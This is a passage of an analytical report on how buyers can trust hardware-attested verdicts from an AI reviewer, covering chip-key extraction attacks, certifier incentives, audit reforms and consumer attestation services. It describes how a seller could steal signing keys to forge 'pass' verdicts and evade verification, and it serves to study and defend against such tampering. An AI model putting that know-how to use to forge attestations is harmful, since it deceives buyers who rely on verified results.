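The opposite preference makes the totals reliable. Lin and Liu describe a school that earns 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one. The school would earn less if it gave a strong student's pass to a weak one, so it has no reason to tamper. A buyer who relies on totals therefore needs to know whether the seller would rather sell its good products or its bad ones.

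Attestation makes swaps harder. The used-car dealer can relabel its cars, but a seller with an attested reviewer would have to spoil a good product's file to make it fail, and rerun or steer the review to make a bad product pass. The seller may be able to do both even if each run produces a genuine verdict.

Totals are also useful only for a large catalogue. Lin and Liu's main model has an unlimited number of cases, and they show that large finite samples can approximate it. With 100 products, an honest seller's passes would often number from 50 to 70, because the number of good products varies too. The earlier seller who overrides one verdict in ten raises the pass rate only from 60% to 64%. A buyer would need totals for about 1,200 products to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If a seller has only one product, a total is no use, and the buyer needs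 the log of individual runs.

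## Deciding how far to trust chip vendors and cloud hosts

Logs, permits and published totals stop the seller from hiding runs only if every verdict the buyer accepts comes from the measured program. A seller with a valid signing key can skip the program, type "pass", sign it and attach evidence that the buyer's software accepts. The buyer has to judge how likely such a forgery is, which depends on the companies that make, check and house the hardware.

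### Who has to be honest, and their reasons to be

| Party | What the buyer relies on it to do | What its failure could let the seller do |
|---|---|---|
| CPU vendor, such as Intel or AMD | Keep its root secrets safe and vouch only for genuine chips | Sign any verdict |
| GPU vendor, here NVIDIA | Do the same for the GPU, and build one that computes correctly | Run the model on a GPU that the seller can tamper with |
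| Verification service | Compare the evidence with the right reference values | Get a different program approved |
| Cloud host | Guard the machine and start it with honest firmware | Reach the machine through an employee |
| Whoever holds the machine | Leave it unopened | Extract the signing key |

Each party also has to be competent, because the seller can use a key leaked by accident as well as one handed over on purpose.

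CPU vendors could forge evidence because, as Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor*, the vendor knows either the chip's signing key or the secret behind it. But a vendor caught forging evidence for one seller would risk its sales to every cloud company, so deliberate fraud over ordinary products seems unlikely. The bigger problem is that vendors have less reason to pay for protection that few customers ask for. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory encryption in server chips as a step back from Intel's earlier PC chips. The change was meant to raise the amount of memory a chip could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

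Legal liability probably adds little pressure. AMD's security bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) disclaims all liability for the use of the products it describes and refers purchasers to their contracts. Our buyer didn't purchase a chip, so it presumably has no such contract.

Cloud hosts also have a reputation to protect. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. She argues that ordering staff to steal from customers makes no commercial sense, because one whistleblower could destroy a multibillion-dollar business.

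That argument is weaker when the order comes from a government. The post describes national security letters, which are US demands for records that the recipient can't tell the customer about. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The post suggests that a state could use legal demands to get access from the host and root keys from the CPU vendor, but calls the part about keys speculative. Demanding signing keys goes much further than demanding records, and few governments would go to that trouble over our seller, though they might over a large exporter whose AI system reports to a foreign regulator.

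Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell their own AI services and also rent servers to competitors. Their AI businesses give them no stake in whether our seller's product passes, but would give them one if the attested report compared a competitor's model with theirs.

The verification service is the easiest party to do without, because the buyer can run the checking software itself, but using a vendor's service is more convenient. Intel offers a combined check with NVIDIA, noting that customers would otherwise need separate services for the CPU and GPU. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, an outside evaluation of such machines on Google Cloud, used both companies' services. Whether the checks are combined or separate, the chipmakers are judging evidence from their own chips.

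### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

The party with the strongest motive to tamper often has physical access to the machine. For example, a seller may own the server that runs its reviewer. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed how little a physical attack now costs.

The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, extracted a signing key for Intel's SGX from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. They say anyone with such a key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code in the open (The Hacker News, 2025). They add that WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, says its team's device costs less than 50 euros and requires only limited access to a server's motherboard.

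TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a seller has on its own server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes, while the Ritual engineer says it takes about 15.

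The researchers obtained Intel signing keys that work for both SGX and TDX, again from a machine with fully trusted status, and could use them to sign evidence for programs running outside any TEE. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's checks while running a language-model interface with no protection. So the GPU's evidence is not an independent check on the CPU's. On AMD's newest chips, they extracted keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This is less serious for our buyer than the loss of the chip's own attestation key.

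In May 2026, a fourth attack removed the need for physical access on one older generation of chips, AMD's EPYC 7003 processors, known as Milan. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the chips' root secret using software alone. The attack requires full administrative control of the server, including its firmware, so the server's owner could carry it out but a customer renting a virtual machine couldn't. Anyone with the secret can sign reports that claim any firmware version, so a report that a Milan chip is up to date no longer proves that it is.

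| Attack | Access | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Intel SGX signing key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, limited | Sensitive data from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX signing keys, and keys held by a program on AMD |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | Administrative control only | Root signing secret of AMD's Milan chips |

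A host can also learn about a protected program by observing its effects on shared hardware. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) note in *TDXRay* that most deployments exclude such leaks from their threat model, which leaves application developers to deal with them. The main danger there is to users' private data, but the program's signing key is also secret, so a builder should take care over how the program handles it.

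### What the vendors replied

Neither CPU vendor promises protection against the memory attacks. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel refers to its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope and leaves that statement unchanged. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its bulletin. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing chips.

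A vendor may still fix a flaw it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw that required physical access. AMD considered it outside the threat model but released updates in December 2025.

AMD's answer to Shen and Qin is less satisfying. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first half of the attack a legacy problem, mitigated in 2021, and says it doesn't work on later firmware. AMD told the researchers that the second half needed no action because it depends on the first. This would reassure a customer whose host keeps the firmware current, but it doesn't help a buyer who suspects the machine's owner, because Shen and Qin's threat model lets the owner reinstall old firmware. Our buyer's software should probably reject Milan evidence unless a trusted host controls the server.

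The vendors' position makes sense for protecting a customer's data in a guarded data centre, which is what they designed TEEs to do. With an attested report, however, the person with physical access to the hardware is often the one whose honesty is in doubt. Suppose the seller earns $100 per sale and the certified reviewer fails 40 of every 100 products. As long as buyers trust the evidence, a seller who steals the key and forges passes for the failed products earns an extra $4,000 per 100 products, so $1,000 of equipment for stealing the key pays for itself after 25 products.

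### How much doubt a sale can survive

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin's *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the buyer a way to base a decision on such doubts. Let x be the report's credibility, the probability that the announced rule produced it. With probability 1 − x, the seller writes the report instead and always writes "pass".

Suppose the certified reviewer passes every good product and a share q of the bad ones. A bad product then gets a pass with probability

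xq + (1 − x)

The buyer buys as long as this is no more than 3/7. Solving for q gives the most lenient reviewer the seller can use:

q = 1 − 4/(7x)

At x = 0.9, q is 1 − 4/6.3, which is the 36.5% given earlier, and the seller still sells 60 products.

As x falls, the reviewer must be stricter to compensate for the overrides. At x = 4/7 (about 57%), q reaches zero, so the reviewer must be perfect. Below that, even a perfect reviewer isn't strict enough, and sales drop from 60 to zero.

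Suppose x depends on three roots of trust, say the CPU vendor, the GPU vendor and the host, and a failure of any one lets the seller write the report. If they fail independently, x is the product of their individual probabilities of not failing.

| Roots | Credibility | Most lenient reviewer (share of bad products passed) | Products sold per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt at all | 100% | 42.9% | 60 |
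| One at 90% | 90% | 36.5% | 60 |
| Three at 90% | 72.9% | 21.6% | 60 |
| Three at 80% | 51.2% | None | 0 |

With three roots, each needs to be at least 83% reliable. If the buyer counts all five parties in the first table, each needs to be about 89% reliable.

Credibility depends heavily on how independent the roots are. Three roots that are each 80% reliable would give a credibility of 80% if they always failed together, but only 40% if no two ever failed at once. A government that can put pressure on all three makes joint failures more likely. That raises x if each root's reliability stays the same, but the pressure presumably also makes each root less reliable.

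The seller usually knows whether it has a stolen key before it announces a reviewer. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* assumes the sender finds out afterwards, but its appendix shows that the payoff results are the same either way. The model also assumes that the buyer knows x, which nobody publishes. A cautious buyer can instead calculate how much trust the certificate requires. If it shows a 36.5% pass rate on bad products, the buyer needs to be at least 90% sure of the hardware and everyone around it.

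When a seller has many products, the buyer can also look at how many pass. A stolen key works on every verdict, so a seller with 100 products who used it freely would have all of them pass, while the 36.5% reviewer would pass about 56. Lin and Liu's result on published totals implies that a seller who stops at 56 to avoid suspicion gains nothing from the key.

### Whether doubt helps or hurts the buyer

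Lower credibility can benefit the receiver. In the central bank example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and a firm can invest 2, 1 or nothing. It invests 2 if the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, and nothing if that chance is below 1/4.

When the report has full credibility, the country's leader commissions a vague one that leaves the firm's belief at either 3/4 or 1/4. The firm invests 1.5 on average and expects a profit of 0.25, the same as without a report. When credibility drops to 2/3, the firm would no longer trust good news from a vague report, so the leader commissions a fully accurate one. The firm then expects a profit of 0.33, even after allowing for interference. Just below 2/3, even a fully accurate report can't persuade the firm to invest 2, so the leader stops trying to inform it and the expected profit falls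 back to 0.25.

The gain comes from information that a trusted sender would have kept back. Our seller keeps nothing back after a fail, because a failed product is certainly bad. So if the seller always uses the most lenient reviewer it can, the buyer makes 70 correct decisions per 100 at any level of credibility. If the seller was already using a perfect reviewer, the buyer does worse, because at x = 0.9 the seller's overrides pass 7 bad products and correct decisions fall from 100 to 93.

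A buyer who overestimates x also loses. If the seller runs the 3/7 reviewer at 90% credibility, a buyer who trusts every pass makes 66 correct decisions, fewer than they would make with no report.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* also proves that whenever commitment benefits the sender, a small loss of credibility sharply lowers the sender's payoff for some starting beliefs and at some level of credibility. These drops rarely happen at full credibility. A slight doubt therefore usually does little harm to a seller on well-guarded hardware, but a seller whose credibility is near 4/7 could lose every sale after one news story about a new attack.

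### Finding out who keeps the machine

Ordinary attestation proves what code is running but not where (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025), so it can't distinguish a chip in a guarded building from one of the same model in the seller's office.

Sakurai's proposal adds the missing statement in a few steps.

1. An organisation checks the vendor's evidence for a machine in its own building and reads the chip's unique identifier.
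2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier.
3. The buyer's software checks the hardware's evidence as usual, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate.

A seller who extracts a key from its own server fails at the third step, because the vendor's certificates tie that key to the seller's chip. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The prototype also covers AMD's and Arm's designs, though Sakurai used an emulator for Arm because no production hardware was available.

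A buyer can trust the certificate only as far as it trusts the organisation that signs it. If the seller signs the certificate for its own machine, the buyer learns nothing new. Sakurai also excludes insiders at the organisation and tampering before delivery.

Several other schemes do a similar job:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider key (VLEK) | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD chips only, and hard for other organisations to use |
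| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel chips only |
| Rezabek and colleagues' Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud provider, through a separate security module | The module has its own flaws and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A group of organisations that verify machines | Costly checks and a majority vote for each addition |

The large cloud companies offer different attestation evidence. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, evidence from Google's Intel and AMD confidential machines carries no Google signature showing that the machine is in a Google building, although work on one was reportedly under way. Microsoft's Azure provides such a signature, but the underlying hardware evidence measures a layer of Microsoft's software instead of the customer's. Amazon's Nitro puts everything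 under one Amazon signature, which is simple to check and makes Amazon the only root of trust.

A simple arrangement for our buyer would be for the seller to rent the machine from a host that has no stake in the sale and vouches for the machine with its signature. The seller can then cheat only with help from someone at the host.

### Using more than one vendor

Adding another vendor to a chain lowers credibility because the buyer then depends on one more party, but adding a second, separate chain raises it. For example, the buyer could require the seller to run the reviewer once on an Intel machine at one host and once on an AMD machine at another, and accept only two matching passes. The seller would then have to defeat both chains to fake a pass.

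In the earlier case that failed, three roots at 80% each gave a credibility of 51.2%. With two independent chains of this kind, the chance that both fail is 0.488 × 0.488, or 23.8%. This raises credibility to 76.2%, and the seller can again sell 60 products with a reviewer that passes 25% of the bad ones.

In practice, both machines would probably use NVIDIA GPUs. If a failure by NVIDIA defeats both chains, credibility is 0.8 × (1 − 0.36²), or 69.6%. That is still enough for a sale, but adding more CPUs or hosts could never raise it above 80%.

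Using two machines adds no protection if the seller holds both, since the 2025 attacks affected both Intel and AMD. The reviewer also has to give the same verdict on both machines, which is easiest to ensure with integer arithmetic. As the Ritual engineer observes, adding operators makes a result harder to fake but also makes secrets harder to keep, because the seller's secret weights could leak from any host.

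### NVIDIA and Hugging Face

A buyer who counts separate vendors also needs to know who owns them. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that NVIDIA had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers download open models (*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). The purchase would give the company that vouches for the GPU control over a main source of the files that run on it.

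This wouldn't let NVIDIA quietly replace a certified model, because the substitute's hash wouldn't match the one in the certificate. That protection fails if the certifier or the buyer copies the expected hash from the Hugging Face page, because NVIDIA would then supply the file, the value to compare it with and the GPU's evidence. The certifier should compute the hash from its own copy and publish it somewhere other than that page.

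The effect on credibility depends on how the buyer was using the two companies. The figures here assume that each is 90% reliable. If a report needed both to be honest, the chance that it was sound would be 81% with two independent companies and might be 90% with one company in both roles, so the purchase could help. If the buyer was using one company to check the other, so that a cheat had to defeat both, the chance would be 99% with independent companies and could fall to 90% under common ownership.

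For our seller's products, NVIDIA has no obvious reason to interfere. The purchase matters more for reports in which NVIDIA has a stake, such as a safety assessment of its own model or a comparison with a competitor's chip. NVIDIA's promise to keep Hugging Face open doesn't address that conflict of interest. A buyer of such a report should ask for evidence that doesn't depend on NVIDIA's keys.

### Withdrawing trust, and doing without it

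When a key is found to have been stolen, the buyer's software has to stop accepting it. Normally the chip vendor has to revoke the key, which can take time. Under Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that vouched for the machine can withdraw its own certificate at once, and checking the list of withdrawn certificates adds less than a millisecond. The organisation should also withdraw the certificate when it sells or retires a machine. Otherwise, a new owner could open the machine while it still appeared to be in the old building.

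Revocation works only after someone discovers that a key has been compromised. WireTap and TEE.fail both extracted keys from machines with fully trusted status, and a seller who did the same would have no reason to report it. The buyer would have to reject the entire Milan generation of chips, since there is no way to tell which owners have extracted the secret.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem because it needs no hardware key. It takes far more computation than a receipt, but the buyer doesn't need one for every verdict. Suppose a seller with a stolen key turns all 40 fails into passes. The buyer picks 5 of the 100 passes at random and asks for proofs that the certified model produced them. The seller can't prove a pass that the model never gave, and the sample has a 93% chance of including at least one false pass. As with sampled reruns, the seller has to commit to its verdicts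 before the buyer picks, and refusing to supply a proof has to count as a failure.

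## Deciding how far to trust auditors and certifiers

With proofs of inference, the buyer no longer has to rely on the chip makers' keys but still has to trust the certifier. A chip vendor attests only that a particular reviewer ran, so even perfect hardware can't correct a mistake in the certified pass rates.

Suppose a certificate lists the reviewer's pass rate for bad products as 36% when it is 60%. The buyer calculates a 54% chance that a passed product is good, and buys. The real chance is 42%. Every hash matches and every signature is valid, so checking them doesn't reveal the error. The error affects every product the reviewer passes until someone withdraws the certificate.

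Running the test inside a TEE limits what a dishonest certifier can do, because the hardware signs the counts. But the certifier still picks the test products, and could pick bad products whose descriptions are so clumsy that almost any reviewer would reject them. The buyer therefore needs to know who pays the certifier and what the certifier gains by approving.

### What a paid certifier chooses to reveal

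*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that can discover a seller's quality and decides what to tell buyers. In some cases, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

For example, suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. Sellers know their product's value but buyers don't, and the certifier can measure it at no cost.

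If the certifier publishes exact values, its most profitable fee is $25. Sellers whose products are worth more than $50 pay it. The others sell without a certificate for $25, their products' average value. Half of sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 across all sellers.

Now suppose the certifier gives the same stamp to everyone who pays, so buyers learn nothing from it. If buyers assume that a product without a stamp is worthless, every seller wants one. A stamped product then sells for the overall average of $50, and the certifier can charge each seller nearly that much. It earns about four times as much this way as it would by informing buyers.

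Our buyer could face a milder version of this. A stamp meaning "passes at most 3/7 of bad products" makes a purchase just worthwhile, but doesn't distinguish a reviewer that passes 42% of bad products from one that passes 5%, so a buyer should ask for the counts. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically treat the exact test results as confidential.

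Sellers in Lizzeri's model can't change their quality, but our seller can, by making its reviewer stricter. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose its quality. In that model, the certifier gives the seller more reason to provide good quality, though quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

Bribery also matters more when a certificate is meant to encourage investment in quality, because the certificate then has to reveal something, which can make a better result worth paying for. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that Lizzeri's result holds even when bribery is possible, because nobody needs to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing.

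### Shopping for an approval

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Competition looks much less promising in models of credit ratings, because the seller in those models controls what buyers see.

In Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), an asset issuer can collect several ratings and disclose only the best. Each agency's estimate is unbiased, but the ratings investors see are too high on average. Skreta and Veldkamp quote Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's, as saying that a bank unhappy with its rating could "tweak the numbers" or try a competitor.

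The bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings inflation appeared only later, which Skreta and Veldkamp attribute to assets becoming more complex. Agencies give similar ratings to a simple asset, so an issuer gains little by shopping around. Ratings of a complex asset differ more, so the issuer gains more, and adding competing agencies makes the bias worse.

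AI reviewers are probably more like the complex assets. Suppose a reviewer's true pass rate for bad products is 50%, and five honest certifiers each test it on 200 of them. If their results differ only by chance, the measured pass rates will have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and the lowest of the five will be about 46% on average. A buyer who saw that figure would still refuse. If the certifiers also use different kinds of test product, the standard deviation might be 10 points. The lowest result would then be about 38% on average, and the buyer would buy.

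The same thing happens with simple approvals. Suppose each certifier independently rejects a lax reviewer 80% of the time. A seller who tries five certifiers will get at least one approval 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and can show only the approvals.

To see the effect on the buyer, suppose half of sellers have a sound reviewer that always wins approval and passes 25% of bad products. The other half have a lax reviewer that passes everything.

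| Certifiers that a lax seller can try | Lax reviewers with an approval to show | Chance of good after an approval and a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 48.9% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 43.7% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 41.5% |

The buyer should stop buying as soon as lax sellers can try two certifiers.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) adds agencies that inflate their ratings to win business. In this model, agencies inflate more when more investors take ratings at face value, or when a damaged reputation costs the agency less. When issuers can shop for ratings, two competing agencies also serve investors worse than a single agency would, if the agencies' rating policy is the same in both cases.

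*The Credit Ratings Game* recommends that issuers pay before learning the proposed rating, and that regulators require disclosure of every rating an agency produces. A later version adds oversight of rating methods. These are theoretical results about finance, and we don't know how much sellers shop around among AI certifiers, but the remedies suit our example well. Payment in advance removes the certifier's reason to please the seller on that job, though it may still want the seller's business next year.

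Attestation could help enforce disclosure. A measured test program can withhold the score until a public log has recorded it, just as the reviewer can withhold a verdict. The log should list applications by seller and task, because a seller could change one comma in the system prompt to get a new hash and then apply again.

The buyer could also require approval from three named certifiers. If the certifiers err independently, all three would approve a lax reviewer only 0.8% of the time. If each approves a sound reviewer 95% of the time, all three would approve it 86% of the time. Certifiers who share a test set will tend to make the same mistakes, so their extra approvals would be much weaker evidence.

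Another option is for buyers to commission the certificates. Skreta and Veldkamp find that this reduces the bias but could cause the market for information to collapse. A large customer might pay for a test anyway, but a small one would probably wait for someone else to pay for one.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. The plants in the experiment described here normally hired and paid their own auditors. The state licensed the auditors, limited how many plants each team could audit, and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably never took all the readings.

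Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Roughly half, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. The others had four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
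- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for particulates (fine matter in the air) as above the legal limit. The back-checkers found 59%. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention.

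| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The reforms therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the new scheme.

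About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system than under the usual one. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the result comes from a few very dirty plants under the usual system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

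The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its responses to readings less than 50% above the limit. More truthful reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed.

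The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300. They also warn that the gains might shrink over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

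### Applying the reforms to AI certifiers

The equivalent for our seller would be a marketplace or regulator that collects a fixed fee, picks the certifier and pays it. The seller then couldn't reward a lenient certifier with more work. Random assignment may be harder than in Gujarat if few firms can test AI systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. They also note that firms in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but say recent American experience shows this isn't enough to keep reporting reliable.

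Back-checks should be easier with AI than with pollution audits, because a second certifier can run exactly the same reviewer on new products. A plant's pollution changes from day to day, so an auditor can blame a discrepancy on timing.

Suppose the original certificate gives a rate of 36% on 200 bad products, but the true rate is 60%. A second test of the same size would expose this, because the expected gap is about five times its standard error. If the true rate is 43%, the expected gap is only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A certifier that slightly understates the rate is hard to catch on one certificate. If it does this on ten certificates and a second certifier repeats all the tests, the combined gap is about 4.5 standard errors.

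Our buyer's decision changes abruptly at 3/7, so a lenient certifier would have reason to report results just below it, as the auditors in Gujarat did with the legal limits. Honest sellers will also tune their reviewers to that limit, so a cluster of certificates just below 3/7 doesn't prove cheating, but back-checks can distinguish cheating from honest tuning.

The back-checker should choose its own test products and inspect the original ones. Otherwise it could repeat a test that the first certifier had made too easy, and get the same misleading result.

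### Web certificates and public logs

Software on the web has a longer history of trusting many certifiers. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browsers accept many authorities, and traditionally any of them could vouch for any site, so an attacker needed to fool or break into only one. A buyer whose software accepts an approval from any of ten AI certifiers has the same weakness.

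In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Someone used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

Engineers at Google responded by developing Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs. Chrome and Safari now reject publicly issued certificates that come without proof that they were logged. In 2015, Google found through these logs that Symantec, a much larger authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Google later phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates.

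A log of AI certificates would expose repeat applications and unexpected approvals, but it would be worse at exposing false certificates. Google can recognise a forged web certificate in a log because it knows which certificates it requested. Nobody can tell from a log entry that a reviewer certified as passing 36% of bad products really passes 60%, so someone has to test the reviewer again to find out.

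### Audit rules in 2026

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its law, SB 315, goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

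From 1 January 2028, Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with that section, whose requirements include publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

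Some of its rules address the problems in the ratings models. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, which makes an unfavourable audit harder to hide. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Section 10 doesn't stop it from hiring a more lenient one the next year, and doesn't provide for back-checks. In these respects, the arrangement is closer to Gujarat's usual system than to the reformed one.

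California bill AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Registration could help buyers identify an auditor with a bad record. But Gujarat already licensed its auditors before the experiment, and they still filed the false reports.

The Illinois audit wouldn't give our buyer the certificate it needs, because Section 10 doesn't require the auditor to hash a pipeline or measure its error rates. If the seller built its reviewer on a covered developer's model, the audit would concern the developer's handling of catastrophic risk, and the buyer would have no measurement to compare with the hash in a receipt. To get certified pass rates for that reviewer, the buyer would have to ask for them in the purchase contract, and should name the certifier there too.

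## Whether ordinary users can check an attested answer

A purchase contract can get the buyer a certificate with the right pass rates, but someone still has to compare that certificate with the receipt attached to each verdict. This takes software that most people who read AI output have never installed. The company that runs the AI often supplies the software.

### What a full check involves

A full check of one "pass" has five steps:

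1. Obtain the receipt and the hardware's evidence.
2. Verify that the signatures lead back to the chip makers.
3. Rebuild the program from its published source code and confirm that the result has the same measurement.
4. Read that source code, or find a review worth trusting.
5. Confirm that the answer on screen is the one the receipt covers.

Software can fetch the evidence, verify the signatures and compare the hashes, which it must do for every answer. Rebuilding the program is also mechanical if the developer has made the build reproducible. One competent person can do it once per version for everyone, as long as everyone's software accepts only that version.

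Reading the code takes judgement, and so does choosing which chip makers, certifiers and reviewers to trust. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* notes that a public log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software. Rebuilding the software successfully doesn't replace reviewing it either. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to the open-source framework dstack, says that the framework's build process guarantees the integrity of the build but not the quality of the code.

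Phala's *Private Inference*, a page from a company that runs confidential servers, describes a service that issues a receipt for every response. But an app may reformat a response before displaying it, and a hash of the reformatted text won't match the receipt. The app therefore has to check the original text, and the reader has to trust the app to display it faithfully. Our buyer can check the answer more easily, by typing the single word "pass" into any checking program.

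### Who does the checking in current services

Several companies run AI services whose servers send attestations to the user's device or browser. These services are mainly meant to keep prompts private, but the reader of an attested report faces the same question of who runs the check.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too complex for the user's device, and Apple's software on that device checks the server. According to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, outsiders can inspect the source code of key components under a limited licence. In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. It also says Apple devices will trust only server software that Apple has approved.

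Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. In its first technical brief, Google said that an external auditor had validated the design, and left deeper independent verification for later. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers the architecture and selected components, and The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) mentions three issues the reviewers found in the attestation mechanism. According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit by September 2026. Devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data.

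Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages inside TEEs, and the WhatsApp app checks the servers' attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 issues, eight of high severity. For example, the servers loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement, so an insider could have introduced malicious code without invalidating the attestation. The attestation also contained nothing fresh from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems. Of the 28 issues, it resolved 16 fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unresolved.

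In Tinfoil's *Launch HN*, the start-up's founders describe a chat page that checks attestation in the user's browser.

| Service | What checks the server | Who outside has examined it | What the user still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's software on the device | Researchers using Apple's tools | Apple's choice of approved software |
| Google Private AI Compute | Software on the device, as announced in September 2026 | NCC Group and an independent auditor | Google's checking software |
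| Meta Private Processing | The WhatsApp app | Trail of Bits | The app, and server software that outsiders can't yet fully rebuild |
| Tinfoil | A page in the browser | An independent website that rates providers | The page that Tinfoil serves |

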